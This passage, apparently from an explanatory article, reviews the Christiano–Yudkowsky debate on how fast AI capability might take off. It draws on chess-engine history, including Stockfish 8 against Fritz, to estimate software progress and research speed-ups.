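
Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from records like this. Christiano argued that progress is smooth wherever many people are already working on a technology, and that important technologies attract such effort before they become powerful. He thought large jumps mostly happen where few people have tried. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find industries that have them, and he expected general AI to be different, much as early humans were different from other apes. They agreed that an AI able to improve itself explosively in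 two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but disagreed about how long before.

### Twenty years of software for a fiftieth of the computing

Hippke later gave Christiano data comparing Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion. Christiano concluded in a December 2021 debate over one of Yudkowsky's essays that a project with chess software from 20 years later could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the leader's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000.

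If the software advantage built up evenly, a team one year ahead could match a rival with about 22% more computing power. This supports Christiano's view that a small project is unlikely to overtake everyone else through a few clever ideas, because a richer rival can buy more computers.

The same experiments also give some support to the opposing view. Christiano added that the ratio would be much more extreme with Deep Blue in place of Fritz. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* points out that IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov if it had had Stockfish 8. Christiano also noted that old programs can hardly reach modern strength however much computing power they get. The amount of computing power a software lead is worth therefore depends on the level of play, so the factor of 50 does not apply generally.

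### The debate since 2025

In 2025 a critic wrote on social media that recent years had shown the chart placing the village idiot next to Einstein to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming dull to seeming brilliant. But he put that time at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and thought AI had arguably reached the dull end only with OpenAI's 2024 models.

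Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, roughly a tenth of the time chess took. It is also much longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky once expected a takeoff to last. Some of his defenders reply that the chart was mainly about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, and that the prediction of a sudden takeoff applies to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

Some people in this debate use chess as evidence about how efficiently AI learns. A person improves far more from 1,000 games than a self-taught engine does, and AlphaZero trained on 44 million. Some conclude that present AI makes up for limited intelligence with vast practice and knowledge. That could explain why programs were slow to cross the range of human chess skill, even if the range of human intelligence is narrow. Others answer that nobody has tried very hard to reduce the number of games, because self-play games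 are so easy to generate. They also point out that game-playing networks are perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a human brain, and that larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

AI systems now do part of AI research, which is the biggest difference between chess and general AI. The chess record can still provide a starting rate. The computing power needed for the same level of play fell fiftyfold in 20 years, halving about every three and a half years. If AI made the research behind such gains ten times faster, and testing kept up, the computing power needed would halve about every four months.

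Chess ratings rose no faster in the 14 years after engines passed the champion than in the 20 years before. In the fastest takeoff that Christiano considered plausible in 2021, by contrast, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the later doublings would fit into a single year.
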